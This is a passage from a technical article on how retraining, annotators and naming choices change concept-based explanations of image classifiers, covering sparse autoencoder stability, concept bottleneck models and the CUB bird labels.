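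Adding more images from one collection also doesn't remove that collection's own patterns, as with ADE20k and Pascal. Schnoor and colleagues observed this kind of problem in the bird experiment. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a vector fitted to all the birds together partly reflects species. The researchers compared its scores with those from a second vector, which contrasted birds with and without the attribute within each species. For some of the smoothed methods, the error relative to this second vector rose modestly as the number of images increased, because the random noise had shrunk and the systematic difference between the two vectors was easier to see.

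## How retraining the explainer changes the concepts it discovers

Some explanation methods learn their concepts from a classifier's activations instead of taking them from example images or a predefined list of words. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same activations can produce different concept dictionaries, which can assign different concepts to the same photo.

### From activations to an explanation

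The procedure has four steps:

1. Run many images through the network and store the activations of one layer. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, a later paper by the first author of *CRAFT*, used the 1.28 million photos of ImageNet. One of their networks, DINOv2, produces separate activations for each patch of a photo, which gave more than 250 million sets of activations.
2. Learn a dictionary of $K$ directions $d_1,\dots,d_K$ that can rebuild each set of activations $h$ as a weighted sum, $h\approx\sum_k z_kd_k$.
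3. Compute the coefficients $z_k$ for the photo in question. The entries with non-zero coefficients are the ones active on it.
4. Name each active entry, as with *CRAFT*, from the images where its coefficient is largest.

Fel and colleagues point out that the main discovery methods all solve this problem under different restrictions. In ACE, one coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0, while *CRAFT* forbids negative numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which copes better with very large collections, allows only a few non-zero coefficients and learns a quick way to compute them:

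$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(E(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat h=\sum_k z_kd_k+b .$$

The matrix $E$ is the encoder and $b$ is an offset. TopK keeps the few largest values, perhaps 40 out of 4,096, and sets the others to zero. An older version uses a ReLU, which sets only negative values to zero, and penalises the sum of the coefficients. Training adjusts the encoder, the offset and the dictionary together to bring $\hat h$ close to $h$.

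The random seed determines the initial encoder and dictionary, and often the order of the training images. Clustering and factorisation usually start from random values too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed for the initial weights of SAEs trained on language models. On Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 entries shared only 30% of their entries across runs.

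### Why several dictionaries fit equally well

Training rewards a dictionary for rebuilding the activations from few entries, and several dictionaries can do this equally well. Imagine that part of a layer's activations varies in four dimensions, evenly in all directions. One run might choose the four coordinate axes as its entries, and another might choose

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

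If coefficients can be negative, either set can reconstruct every point exactly. But every entry in one set has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every entry in the other, so none of the concepts found with one seed reappear with the other. If most points lay along the axes, sparsity would favor the first set, because each of those points needs one entry from the first set but four from the second. If the points are spread evenly in all directions, the seed determines which set the explainer learns.

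In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders (SAEs), each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of the language model GPT-2. They counted an entry as recurring in another run if that run had an entry whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, an entry recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but few entries were near that average. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

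The unstable entries occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, with an effective dimension of 59–65% of the layer's size compared with 80–81%. They also occupied much the same region in every run. A classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable entries by their directions did almost as well on another run's. For these entries, the region is more reproducible than any direction within it, just as the combined weight of "bed" and "pillow" is more stable than either weight alone.

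Unstable entries also had less influence on the language model. Reconstruction and next-word prediction degraded less when Gerasimov and colleagues removed unstable entries than when they removed stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable entries because those are active less often. If image classifiers behave the same way, the most important concepts in an explanation will be more stable than the dictionary as a whole. But Fel and colleagues found a counterexample in vision, where the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another. The cosine similarity between the concept and its match was 0.58.

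One remedy is to keep the entries that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries from several runs, removed near-duplicates and used the most frequently recurring ones to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE rebuilt the activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

### Pairing the entries of two dictionaries

Entry 12 in one run has no special relation to entry 12 in another, so a comparison must first pair the entries. The usual stability score pairs them one to one in the way that gives the highest average cosine similarity:

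$$\mathrm{Stability}(D,D')=\max_{\pi}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(d_k,d'_{\pi(k)}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ matches each entry of the first dictionary to a different entry in the second. Some versions ignore the sign of the cosine. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying every one, which would be impossible for thousands of entries.

A small example with invented similarities shows why pairing the closest entries first isn't good enough:

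| | Run 2, entry A | Run 2, entry B | Run 2, entry C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, entry 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Run 1, entry 2 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Run 1, entry 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Greedy pairing starts with the largest value, 0.9, and pairs 1 with A. The largest value left is 0.3, which pairs 3 with C and leaves 2 with B at 0.2. The average is (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2)/3 = 0.47. The Hungarian algorithm skips the 0.9 match and pairs 1 with B, 2 with A and 3 with C, for an average of (0.8 + 0.85 + 0.3)/3 = 0.65. The greedy score would make the two runs look much less alike than they are.

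A third option is to match each entry in run 1 to its nearest neighbour, even if that neighbour already has a match. The average is then 0.68, because 1 and 2 are both matched to A. This is quicker to compute but can hide that B has no partner. The difference hardly mattered in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, where the two rules agreed on about 98% of the matched entries.

An average score doesn't show how agreement is distributed across concepts. Fel and colleagues found a score of around 0.5 for TopK SAEs on DINOv2 and suggested, as a first approximation, that half the concepts remain and half are new. The four-dimensional example has the same score even though no concept remains, because every pair has an absolute similarity of 0.5. Distinguishing these cases requires the similarity of each pair. A score of 0.5 is far above chance in either case, since the nearest neighbour among 4,096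 random directions in 768 dimensions has an average cosine similarity of about 0.13.

### Entries made from data points

Fel and colleagues proposed to stabilise dictionaries by limiting where their entries can lie. An ordinary SAE can place an entry anywhere in activation space, even in a direction that no image produces. In an archetypal SAE, every entry is a mixture of real activations:

$$d_k=\sum_j w_{kj}\,c_j,\qquad w_{kj}\ge0,\qquad \sum_j w_{kj}=1 .$$

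For example, an entry could be 70% of one data point and 30% of another. Mixing hundreds of millions of points would be impractical, so the points $c_j$ are the centres of 32,000 clusters found by k-means. A relaxed version, RA-SAE, lets each entry move a limited distance from its mixture.

The researchers compared the methods on DINOv2, using dictionaries of 2,000 concepts and four runs that differed only in the seed:

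| Method | Variance of activations explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| ReLU SAE | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

The two NMF methods, which are related to the factorisation in *CRAFT*, were stable but reconstructed the activations poorly. RA-SAE appeared to combine their stability with the accuracy of a TopK SAE. It also found some very specific concepts, such as one that responded to barbers but not their clients and another that responded to the shadows of dogs.

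### A shared starting point

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the comparison was unfair. In the published implementation, each entry of an archetypal SAE starts as exactly one cluster centre, and every run uses the same centres, so the two dictionaries are identical before training begins. Ordinary SAEs start from different random dictionaries, so any agreement between them has to come from training.

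To separate the effect of the mixture rule from that of the shared start, Brzozowski and Chung trained four versions on DINOv2 and on Pythia-160m, a small language model. They measured distance, which is 1 minus the stability score, so lower values mean closer agreement:

| Version | Distance, vision | Variance explained, vision | Distance, language | Variance explained, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
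| Ordinary SAE, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Archetypal SAE without the mixture rule, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |
| Ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The last two rows match because removing the mixture rule turns an archetypal SAE into an ordinary one. When training runs shared the same starting point, the ordinary SAE was more stable than the archetypal one and also reconstructed the activations better. The mixture rule therefore did not produce the stability in these tests.

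Brzozowski and Chung distinguish convergence, in which runs start apart and move together, from agreement at the end of training, which can be produced by giving every run the same start. They tested convergence on Pythia-160m by giving the archetypal SAE random starts, like the ordinary SAE. The mixture rule slowed convergence. Over 50 million tokens (word fragments), the distance between the archetypal SAE's runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35, while the ordinary SAE's fell to 0.17. These distances were measured using nearest neighbours, so they aren't comparable with the values in the table.

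Their second criticism is of the metric, cosine similarity, which depends on angles measured from the origin. If all the activations lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, even unrelated points look similar. The cluster centres for DINOv2 had an average cosine similarity of 0.30 with one another, which fell to zero when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. *Archetypal SAE* describes a preprocessing step that would have removed this offset, but they found no such step in the public notebook or code library. They subtracted the mean in their own tests, so this flaw doesn't affect the results in the table.

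The vision test is small, using the public notebook's settings and photos of a single class, rabbits. Its archetypal SAE reached a stability of only 0.76, compared with the 0.93 published for ImageNet. Brzozowski and Chung tested convergence only on a language model. The mixture rule might still help independent runs converge on a large image collection, but the published comparison can't establish this. Fel and colleagues also found a similar pattern after changing 5% or 10% of the data, which would answer the criticism only if each run had computed new cluster centres. They do not appear to have published a reply as of October 2026.

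A shared start is still useful to a team that wants to reproduce its own explanations, but it is less reassuring about the concepts themselves, because another team that clusters a different sample of images will have a different starting point. Archetypal SAEs may also have advantages unrelated to stability. On a ResNet50 with a dictionary of about 32,000 entries, the RA-SAE entry closest to each class's direction in the final layer had an average similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.31 for a TopK SAE. This result was not part of the ablation.

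### One dictionary, two explanations

The explanation of a photo can change even if retraining produces the same dictionary. The explanation lists the dictionary entries active on that photo, and the same dictionary can often describe the same activations in more than one way. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) use an example dictionary to prove that this can happen in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*.

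Let a layer have two activations and let the dictionary have four entries, to which I attach invented names: "bed" (1, 0), "lamp" (0, 1), "hotel room" (0.89, 0.45) and "reading corner" (0.45, 0.89). A photo has the activations (4, 3). Two descriptions fit it exactly, apart from rounding:

- 4 × bed + 3 × lamp
- 3.73 × hotel room + 1.49 × reading corner

Both descriptions use two dictionary entries. If one run's encoder learns the first description and another run's encoder learns the second, the dictionaries match perfectly but the explanations share no concepts.

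Nelson and colleagues therefore measure two kinds of agreement. They pair the entries with the Hungarian algorithm and average the cosine similarities, ignoring signs. Then they use the same pairing to compare which entries are active on each input, dividing the number active in both runs by the number active in at least one (IoU). They made three successive changes to a TopK SAE. The first allows negative coefficients, so that a dictionary doesn't need separate entries for opposite directions. The second penalises overlap between entries that are likely to be active together. The third replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines its answer over five steps. The version with the first two changes is called iSAE, for identifiable SAE. On DINOv2, the results were:

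| Version | Reconstruction error | Dictionary agreement | Agreement on active entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| With overlap penalty as well (iSAE) | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

Adding the overlap penalty made the dictionaries agree slightly less but the active entries agree more, so neither measure can replace the other. The best reconstruction came with the lowest agreement on both measures.

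With 40 entries active on each image patch, an IoU of 0.519 corresponds to about 27 shared entries, and 0.585 to about 30. iSAE modestly increases the overlap, but about a quarter of the active entries still change from one run to the next.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that the dictionary and the coefficients are nearly unique if the reconstruction error is small, entries that appear together overlap little, and the data contain sufficiently varied combinations of entries. After the paper was accepted, they found that one assumption about this variety was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one. The guarantee becomes exact only as the reconstruction error approaches zero. On artificial data, the five-step version came close to that limit, with an error of 0.001 and 0.997 agreement on active entries. Errors of around 0.2 on DINOv2 allow much more disagreement.

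Stability also depends heavily on the training procedure, so a score from one paper is a poor guide to the stability of an SAE that someone else has trained. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, Nelson and colleagues report a dictionary agreement of 0.84, while Fel and colleagues report 0.54. The two teams used different dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and starting values, among other things. Studies also disagree about which type of SAE is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than ReLU ones, as did Fel and colleagues, but Brzozowski and Chung note that Song and colleagues (2025) found the reverse. One suggested explanation is that the studies had different numbers of dead entries, which are never active.

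### Solving for the coefficients of each image

An encoder computes the coefficients of every image with the same learned formula, which is fast but imprecise. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspect that these imprecise coefficients push the dictionary in different directions in different runs. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. It solves a separate problem for each input:

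$$\min_{z\ge0}\ \tfrac12\Big\lVert h-b-\sum_k z_kd_k\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k z_k .$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes large coefficients. In the invented photo, the coefficients sum to 7 with "bed" and "lamp" but to 5.22 with "hotel room" and "reading corner". With a small $\lambda$, every run with this dictionary produces the second description. The rule makes the description repeatable, but is not evidence that the classifier treats the photo as a hotel room with a reading corner.

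ConSDL does this throughout training, in three repeated steps:

1. Solve for the coefficients of a batch of inputs.
2. Keep the active entries and recalculate their coefficients without the penalty, which had made them too small.
3. Update the dictionary with these coefficients, and penalise pairs of very similar entries that are active on the same input.

Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on two vision networks, CLIP and DINOv2, and two language models, using three dictionary sizes, three sparsity levels and three seeds. They paired the dictionary entries from two runs and measured coefficient agreement as the correlation between paired entries' coefficients across many inputs. ConSDL averaged 0.84 for dictionary agreement and 0.78 for coefficient agreement. These scores were 17.6% and 35.9% above the averages for six other SAE methods, which implies that those averages were about 0.71 and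 0.57.

The advantage over the strongest competitor on each measure was smaller, at 1.9% for dictionaries and 13.3% for coefficients. The coefficient figure is more relevant to explaining single photos. The competitors did not include archetypal SAEs, and the one called iSAE is not Nelson and colleagues' method.

Duplicate entries can also inflate dictionary agreement. In a test on CLIP with 12,288 entries, a simpler version of ConSDL without step 2 and the similarity penalty scored 0.84 for dictionaries and 0.72 for coefficients, while the full version scored 0.78 and 0.66. But 9,270 of the simpler version's entries were duplicates, compared with one in the full version. Dictionaries from two runs will match well if both repeat a few common directions thousands of times. Anyone who reports a stability score should therefore also report how many distinct entries the dictionary contains.

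In this CLIP setting, about 9,000 of ConSDL's entries had an average similarity above 0.7 with their partners in other runs, compared with about 4,000 for a ReLU SAE. Roughly a quarter of ConSDL's entries still lacked a close counterpart. The method also takes more resources to train, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on fairly small networks. The coefficient agreement of 0.78 is an average over entries and inputs, not the probability that two runs will name the same top concepts for a particular photo, which also depends on how each run estimates importance.

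### Retraining a concept bottleneck model

All of these runs explain the same unchanged network, but retraining a concept bottleneck model changes the classifier itself, so two conflicting explanations may both be correct. Once training is over, the model's weights determine how much each concept contributes to the prediction for a given photo, and recomputing those contributions always gives the same values.

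*Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* measures how different such models can be while remaining about equally accurate. The study trains ten models together on top of one pretrained vision network. The original weights stay frozen, but each model has its own small correction to them, its own concept predictors and its own final layer. If $W$ is a frozen weight matrix, model $m$ uses $W+U_mV_m$, where $U_m$ and $V_m$ are much smaller matrices. Training balances three goals:

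- a low class error in the worst of the ten models;
- a low concept error in the worst of the ten models;
- a low cosine similarity between the concept values that different models predict for the same image.

For comparison, the researchers trained ten separate models from different random seeds and used the one most accurate on validation images as the reference. They counted a model as equally accurate if its combined class and concept error was within 0.03 of the reference's, which allows a loss of about 1.5 percentage points on each. The ten jointly trained models usually met this limit. On animal photos and CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photos, their class accuracy was comparable to or better than that of the alternatives, though their concept accuracy was slightly lower on CIFAR-10.

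The researchers then listed the ten most influential concepts of each qualifying model and counted how many different concepts appeared across the lists. Identical models would give a count of 10.

| Dataset | Different random seeds | Trained to differ |
|---|---|---|
| AwA2 (50 animals) | 43 | 59 |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 51 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 everyday classes) | 36 | 61 |
| HAM10000 (7 skin diagnoses) | 36 | 57 |
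| CelebA (faces) | 6 | 6 |

CelebA had only six concepts, so it could not show a difference. On the other datasets, changing the seed alone brought 36 to 51 concepts into the top tens. On AwA2, half of the 85 available concepts appeared. The gap between the columns is harder to interpret, because a method with fewer qualifying models has fewer top-ten lists to count.

The class "beaver" shows how five of the jointly trained models differed. One relied mostly on what a beaver lacks, such as stripes and the ability to fly. Another gave weight to chewing teeth and small size. A third relied mainly on the absence of hands. The models predicted all these concepts correctly, so they differed in which correct predictions they relied on.

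This probably explains how the models could have such different concept values without losing much concept accuracy. For bobcats and leopards, the average cosine similarity between models was 0.16, compared with 0.85 for models from different seeds. Two models can both predict that an animal has paws and no hands, but one may assign a large value to the paws and the other to the hands. These differences in size change each concept's contribution and therefore the explanation.

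An intervention confirmed that the models used different evidence. The researchers took eight concepts relevant to tigers, including stripes, claws and orange, and reversed the predicted values of five at a time. When the same five were reversed, some models lost no accuracy on tigers, while others lost up to 99.5%. The researchers also checked whether the differences between models came from leakage, meaning extra class information encoded in the concept values. On AwA2, leakage was 0.157, slightly lower than the 0.184 in similar models trained without the diversity goal.

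The study deliberately looks for models that differ, so its ten models show how far similarly accurate models can diverge. The models trained from different seeds are a better guide to ordinary retraining. The choice among the ten can affect more than the explanation. On CelebA, the researchers compared how often each model correctly recognised wavy hair in younger and older people. The gap between the two groups ranged from 0.001 to 0.059 across the ten models, although their overall accuracy was similar.

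## How the people who label and name concepts change the explanation

Even if every training run produced the same dictionary, two people could still name the same entry differently. People also influence the explanation before naming, when annotators mark concepts in the probe images, which affects the weights. Afterward, the reader has to find the named concepts in the photo.

### One worker per photo or one vote per species

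CUB-200-2011, the bird collection that Koh and colleagues used, contains 11,788 photos of 200 species. Each photo's labels came from one worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who marked which of 312 attributes were present and rated each answer from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). Researchers who test concept bottleneck models usually use Koh and colleagues' version, which has 112 attributes and gives every photo of a species the same labels, decided by majority vote.

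Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the two sets of labels. The worker's label and the species label agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs, so about 20 of the 112 labels differ for an average photo. Counting only the labels with a certainty of 4, which keeps about 55% of the pairs, raises agreement to just 84%. Unsure workers therefore account for little of the mismatch. Saralajew and colleagues identify three causes:

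- **The concept is not visible.** The species label still marks it as present, as with the crow whose wings are out of sight.
- **Birds of one species differ.** Suppose that 60% of a species' photos show males with a red wing patch. The vote then gives a red patch to every female as well. If only 40% showed males, the vote would take the patch away from all of them.
- **The worker made a mistake.** In one photo that shows only a bird's head, the worker marked features of the body and tail.

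In about 65% of the disagreements, the worker marked a concept that the species label lacks. A hidden concept normally causes the opposite disagreement, where the species label includes the concept but the worker doesn't mark it. Hidden concepts can therefore directly explain only about 35% of the disagreements, and most of the rest must come from variation within species or from mistakes. Saralajew and colleagues still call visibility a primary driver, because agreement was lowest for the concepts that workers often couldn't see. Both findings could be true if workers sometimes guessed at hidden parts.

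The 82% agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most attributes are absent from most birds. If, for illustration, 80% of the labels in each set were "absent", unrelated labels would agree on 68% of pairs. For the same reason, the paper's appendix gives weak evidence that the two sets are "substantially consistent" when it reports that models trained on one score 78% to 84% on the other. Two standard models trained on the workers' labels scored about 80% on those labels, but their AUC was only 64% to 67%, where guessing gives 50%. Much of their accuracy probably came from predicting "absent".

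Labels also affect the explanation of a classifier that was never trained on them. Suppose the linear model on concept labels has only "bed" in its list. If labelling errors are unrelated to anything else the classifier responds to, the formula from the bathtub example applies, so the fitted weight is the weight with perfect labels times $P(\text{bed}\mid\text{marked})-P(\text{bed}\mid\text{not marked})$.

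Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the photos contain a bed and that "bed" has a weight of 4 with perfect labels. One annotator marks only half of the beds and wrongly marks 5% of the other photos. Then 71% of the photos marked "bed" contain one, as do 12% of the unmarked photos, and the weight falls to 4 × (0.71 − 0.12), or about 2.4. If the list also included "pillow", the weight of "pillow" would rise to make up some of the difference, as it does when "bed" is missing from the list.

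Researchers have tried to train models that tolerate labelling errors. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) adds noise to the CUB labels, with a probability of 0.1 for labels of certainty 4, 0.2 for certainty 3 and so on. With this noise, a concept bottleneck model trained with the usual objective identified the species in 73.3% of cases, and one trained with a preference-based objective did so in 79.3%. But the noise is random, whereas the errors from a species vote are the same in many photos.

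Automatic labelling avoids both the vote and the workers. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) use a model called GroundedSAM to find and outline attributes from a list in each photo. They keep an attribute only if the model finds it in enough photos of the class, and build concept vectors from the outlined regions. Each photo gets its own labels, but the labelling model may repeat a mistake throughout the collection, as Grounding DINO did with the synthetic shapes.

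### What "yellow wing" refers to

To test how well visible attributes can identify a species, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the workers' labels alone, without the photos. The best one identified 37.5% of species correctly. Guessing would give 0.5%, and a standard concept bottleneck model trained on the species labels reached 72.6%. Visible attributes could identify more species than the 37.5% suggests, because the workers made mistakes and yes-or-no labels can't record the shades and proportions in a photo. Still, the gap is large enough to ask what the model uses besides these attributes.

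No two species have the same list of species labels, so a model that recognises the species can get every label right without detecting any of the concepts in the photo. A model that reproduced the workers' labels perfectly would score only 82% on the species labels. Standard models score about 95%, so they must often predict concepts that are typical of the species but not visible in the photo.

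Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes every concept score from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so that they could locate the evidence for each concept. They trained one version on species labels and another on the workers' labels. For each correctly predicted concept, they then checked whether the patch used to predict it lay within about 34 pixels of the right part of the bird, in an image 224 pixels wide.

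| Part that the concept describes | Near the right part, species labels | Near the right part, workers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species labels, the model usually based wing and tail concepts on the head. The head is the best clue to the species, and the species determines all the labels, so the head predicts "yellow wing" as well as it predicts "black bill". In effect, "yellow wing" means "the head of a species that has yellow wings". A second test supports this interpretation. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by an average of 0.755, on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of the concepts for those parts by only 0.135.

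The workers' labels reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Saralajew and colleagues also compared concepts that share a description but belong to different parts, such as a white wing and a white belly. The patch was closer to the correct part in 57% of cases with the workers' labels and 52% with species labels, where chance is 50%. Results for tails and legs were poor with both kinds of label, possibly because these parts are small.

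The two versions are different classifiers, so a difference between their explanations is not instability as defined here. But both may list "yellow wing" for the same photo even when one responds to the wing and the other to the head. An auditor who compared only the names would miss this difference and record perfect agreement.

### Five people name the same heatmaps

With discovered concepts, the words in the explanation come entirely from the person who names them. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much those words depend on the person. They used a CUB classifier and 12 of its species:

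1. For each species, they trained a small add-on network that reduced the classifier's 4,096 features to five and reproduced the class score as a weighted sum of those five.
2. For each photo, they kept the fewest features that made up at least 90% of the positive part of the score, and drew a heatmap for each. The 691 photos yielded 1,502 heatmaps, or about two per photo.
3. Five annotators each sorted the heatmaps of a species into groups and named the groups. They could leave unclear heatmaps unnamed.
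4. The explanation of a photo was the set of names given to its heatmaps, with "other" for any unnamed one.

For most species, the annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the heatmaps unnamed. Some of these highlighted the edge of the photo or a patch of background, while others made sense but had too few similar heatmaps to form a group. Most photos had at least one named heatmap, but most annotators named every heatmap in fewer than half of the photos. The annotators largely agreed on which heatmaps could be named, since usually either all five named a heatmap or none did.

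To compare two people's groups of heatmaps, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues matched the groups one to one, as the Hungarian algorithm does for dictionary entries, and counted the heatmaps that fell into matching groups. They also tried a looser rule that lets one group match several. Suppose one person puts ten heatmaps under "wing", and another puts six of them under "open wing" and four under "body". Agreement is 60% under the one-to-one rule and 100% under the looser rule.

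| Comparison of two annotators | Average |
|---|---|
| Heatmaps that both named, out of those that at least one named | 79% |
| Of those both named, heatmaps in matching groups (one to one) | 78% |
| The same, if one group can match several | 91% |
| Of those in one-to-one matches, heatmaps with equivalent names | 57% |
| The same, if one name may cover only part of the other | 98% |

Multiplying the strict figures gives a rough estimate that two people would give equivalent names to about 35% (0.79 × 0.78 × 0.57) of the heatmaps that at least one of them named. For a photo with two heatmaps that both people named, their full explanations would match about 20% of the time if agreement on one heatmap were independent of agreement on the other.

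The 98% does not mean near-perfect agreement, because it counts "wing" and "wing and eye" as compatible although only the second includes the eye. Such differences can affect whether a user trusts the classifier. One annotator's names explained 88% of the black-capped vireo photos with "eye" alone, and Hamidi-Haines and colleagues remark that a user might then question whether the classifier is robust. If an annotator called the same region "head", the user would have much less reason to worry. For this species, two annotators' groups matched for 86% of heatmaps on average, but only 35% of the matched heatmaps had equivalent names.

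Five annotators are enough to show that people can turn the same heatmaps into different explanations, but too few to estimate how often this happens in general. They form ten pairs, and each person belongs to four of them, so one unusual annotator affects 40% of the comparisons. For Brewer's blackbird, the share of equivalent names ranged from 0% for one pair to 100% for another. Bird parts also have familiar names, so agreement could well be lower for textures or skin lesions.

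The study also casts doubt on the usual practice of giving each discovered concept a single name. Depending on the annotator, only 48% to 58% of the named heatmaps from a feature belonged to that feature's most common group, so one name per feature would have misdescribed about half of them. Features from newer methods may be more consistent, but this is worth checking before applying one name to every photo.

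### Synonyms, levels and groupings

Suppose the twelve image crops that most strongly show a discovered concept are all of gull wings. One person names the concept "bird", another "gull" and a third "wing". All three names fit the crops, but they lead to different expectations about other photos. A crow should contain the concept if "bird" is right but not if "gull" is. A close-up of a gull's head should contain it if "bird" or "gull" is right but not if "wing" is. Choosing between the names therefore requires checking photos beyond the original crops, such as ones of crows and gull heads.

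People tend to prefer one level of generality when naming things. Psychologists led by Eleanor Rosch showed in 1976 that people name and recognise things fastest at a middle "basic level", such as "apple" rather than "fruit" or "Granny Smith". Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen (2020) review this research in *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* and note that experts can be just as quick at a more specific level in their own field. A birdwatcher might therefore write "herring gull" where most people would write "bird", and the explanations would name different concepts even though both labels are correct.

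Even people who know the theory don't always agree on the basic level. Two of the researchers followed written instructions to label 518 concepts as basic or not, and agreed on 453. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73. For example, one considered "berry" basic, while the other chose "strawberry" and "blackberry". So telling annotators to "use the most natural word" would reduce variation in names but not eliminate it.

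Synonyms are a less serious problem. Readers expect to see the same thing in every photo whether the label is "beak" or "bill", so researchers can use a thesaurus to merge the two labels before comparing explanations. They can also use a word list to link "gull" to "bird", as long as they record that "bird" is more general.

Differences in grouping are the hardest to reconcile because renaming the groups cannot resolve them. One annotator's "eye" group overlapped with another's "head", "eye" and "head and wing" groups, so replacing "eye" with any one of those names would be wrong for some of the heatmaps. The only reliable comparison is between the groups of images themselves, which requires annotators to record the images behind each name.

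Researchers often test whether a concept is understandable by asking people to name it freely. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020), participants describe each concept in one or two words, and the concept's score is the average similarity between their descriptions. The researchers measured similarity with GloVe, which represents each word by a vector based on the words that appear near it in text. They avoided ready-made labels because these could make a concept look more interpretable than it is. However, "wing" and "tail" appear near similar words, so a concept may still get a fairly high score when people name different parts of a bird.

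A low score is also ambiguous, because participants may see no common pattern, or may see one but lack a word for it. In the 72-user study in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), participants can write "no pattern". The survey instructions in *FaCT* (2025) warn participants that a concept can be visually obvious yet hard to put into words. Participants in *Discover-then-Name* rate the consistency of the images and the accuracy of the name separately, so a badly named concept can be distinguished from an incoherent one that renaming wouldn't fix.

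### Names chosen by a model

Dictionaries with thousands of entries are too large for people to name by hand, so researchers increasingly use models. The procedure in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) starts by training a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors to separate images that show the concept from images that don't. Because CLIP places words and images in the same space, the classifier can also score words. The name is the highest-scoring word from a list $V$ of 20,000 common English words:

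$$\text{name}=\arg\max_{w\in V}\ q\cdot t_w ,$$

where $q$ is the classifier's direction and $t_w$ is CLIP's vector for the word $w$.

With the same inputs and a classifier fitted in the same way, this rule always gives the same name. But it discards the margin between the top word and the next. Suppose "gull" scores 0.31, "bird" 0.30 and "wing" 0.29. Another training seed could produce a slightly different direction that puts "bird" first, and removing "gull" from the list would certainly put "bird" first. Reporting the top three words with their scores would show readers how close the scores were.

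Another approach is to ask a model for a free description, as *ConceptScope* (2025) does to get phrases such as "knitted fabric" and "yellow objects". Phrases can be more precise than single words, but they also leave more room for synonyms and different levels of detail.

A concept's name can also depend on which model names it. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares colour names from people and from models that process both images and text. The models agree well with people on typical colours but less well on others. Some models use only core colour terms, while others add words such as "light" or "dark". The name given to a colour can also depend on the object. A concept that responds to one shade of orange might therefore get one name if its top images show carrots and another if they show foxes.

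Two models can name the same concept differently, just as two people can. In *A Variability-Based Framework for Interpretable Naming in Formal and Relational Concept Analysis* (2026), Claude and ChatGPT named 28 concepts, each defined by a set of shared attributes. They agreed on 16 names, and the human judges accepted 11 of those, so agreement between two models doesn't guarantee that people will accept a name. The task involved few concepts and no images, so these rates may not carry over to visual concepts.

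Researchers now use models to check thousands of automatically generated concept names. In *CFM* (2026), the language model gpt-5-mini decides whether each of the top ten concepts named for a photo is present in it. Each naming method has its own vocabulary, and one full of common objects would score well by chance, so the researchers also score ten random names from the same vocabulary. *CFM*'s names beat this baseline by 42.8 percentage points. The test catches names for things that aren't in the photo, but it can't distinguish between "animal", "dog" and "terrier" for a photo of a terrier, since all three are present.

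To isolate the effect of the naming rule, *DisParQ* (2026) applies several rules to the same image regions, keeping the model and dataset fixed. Without this control, differences in names could just as well come from differences in the discovered concepts.

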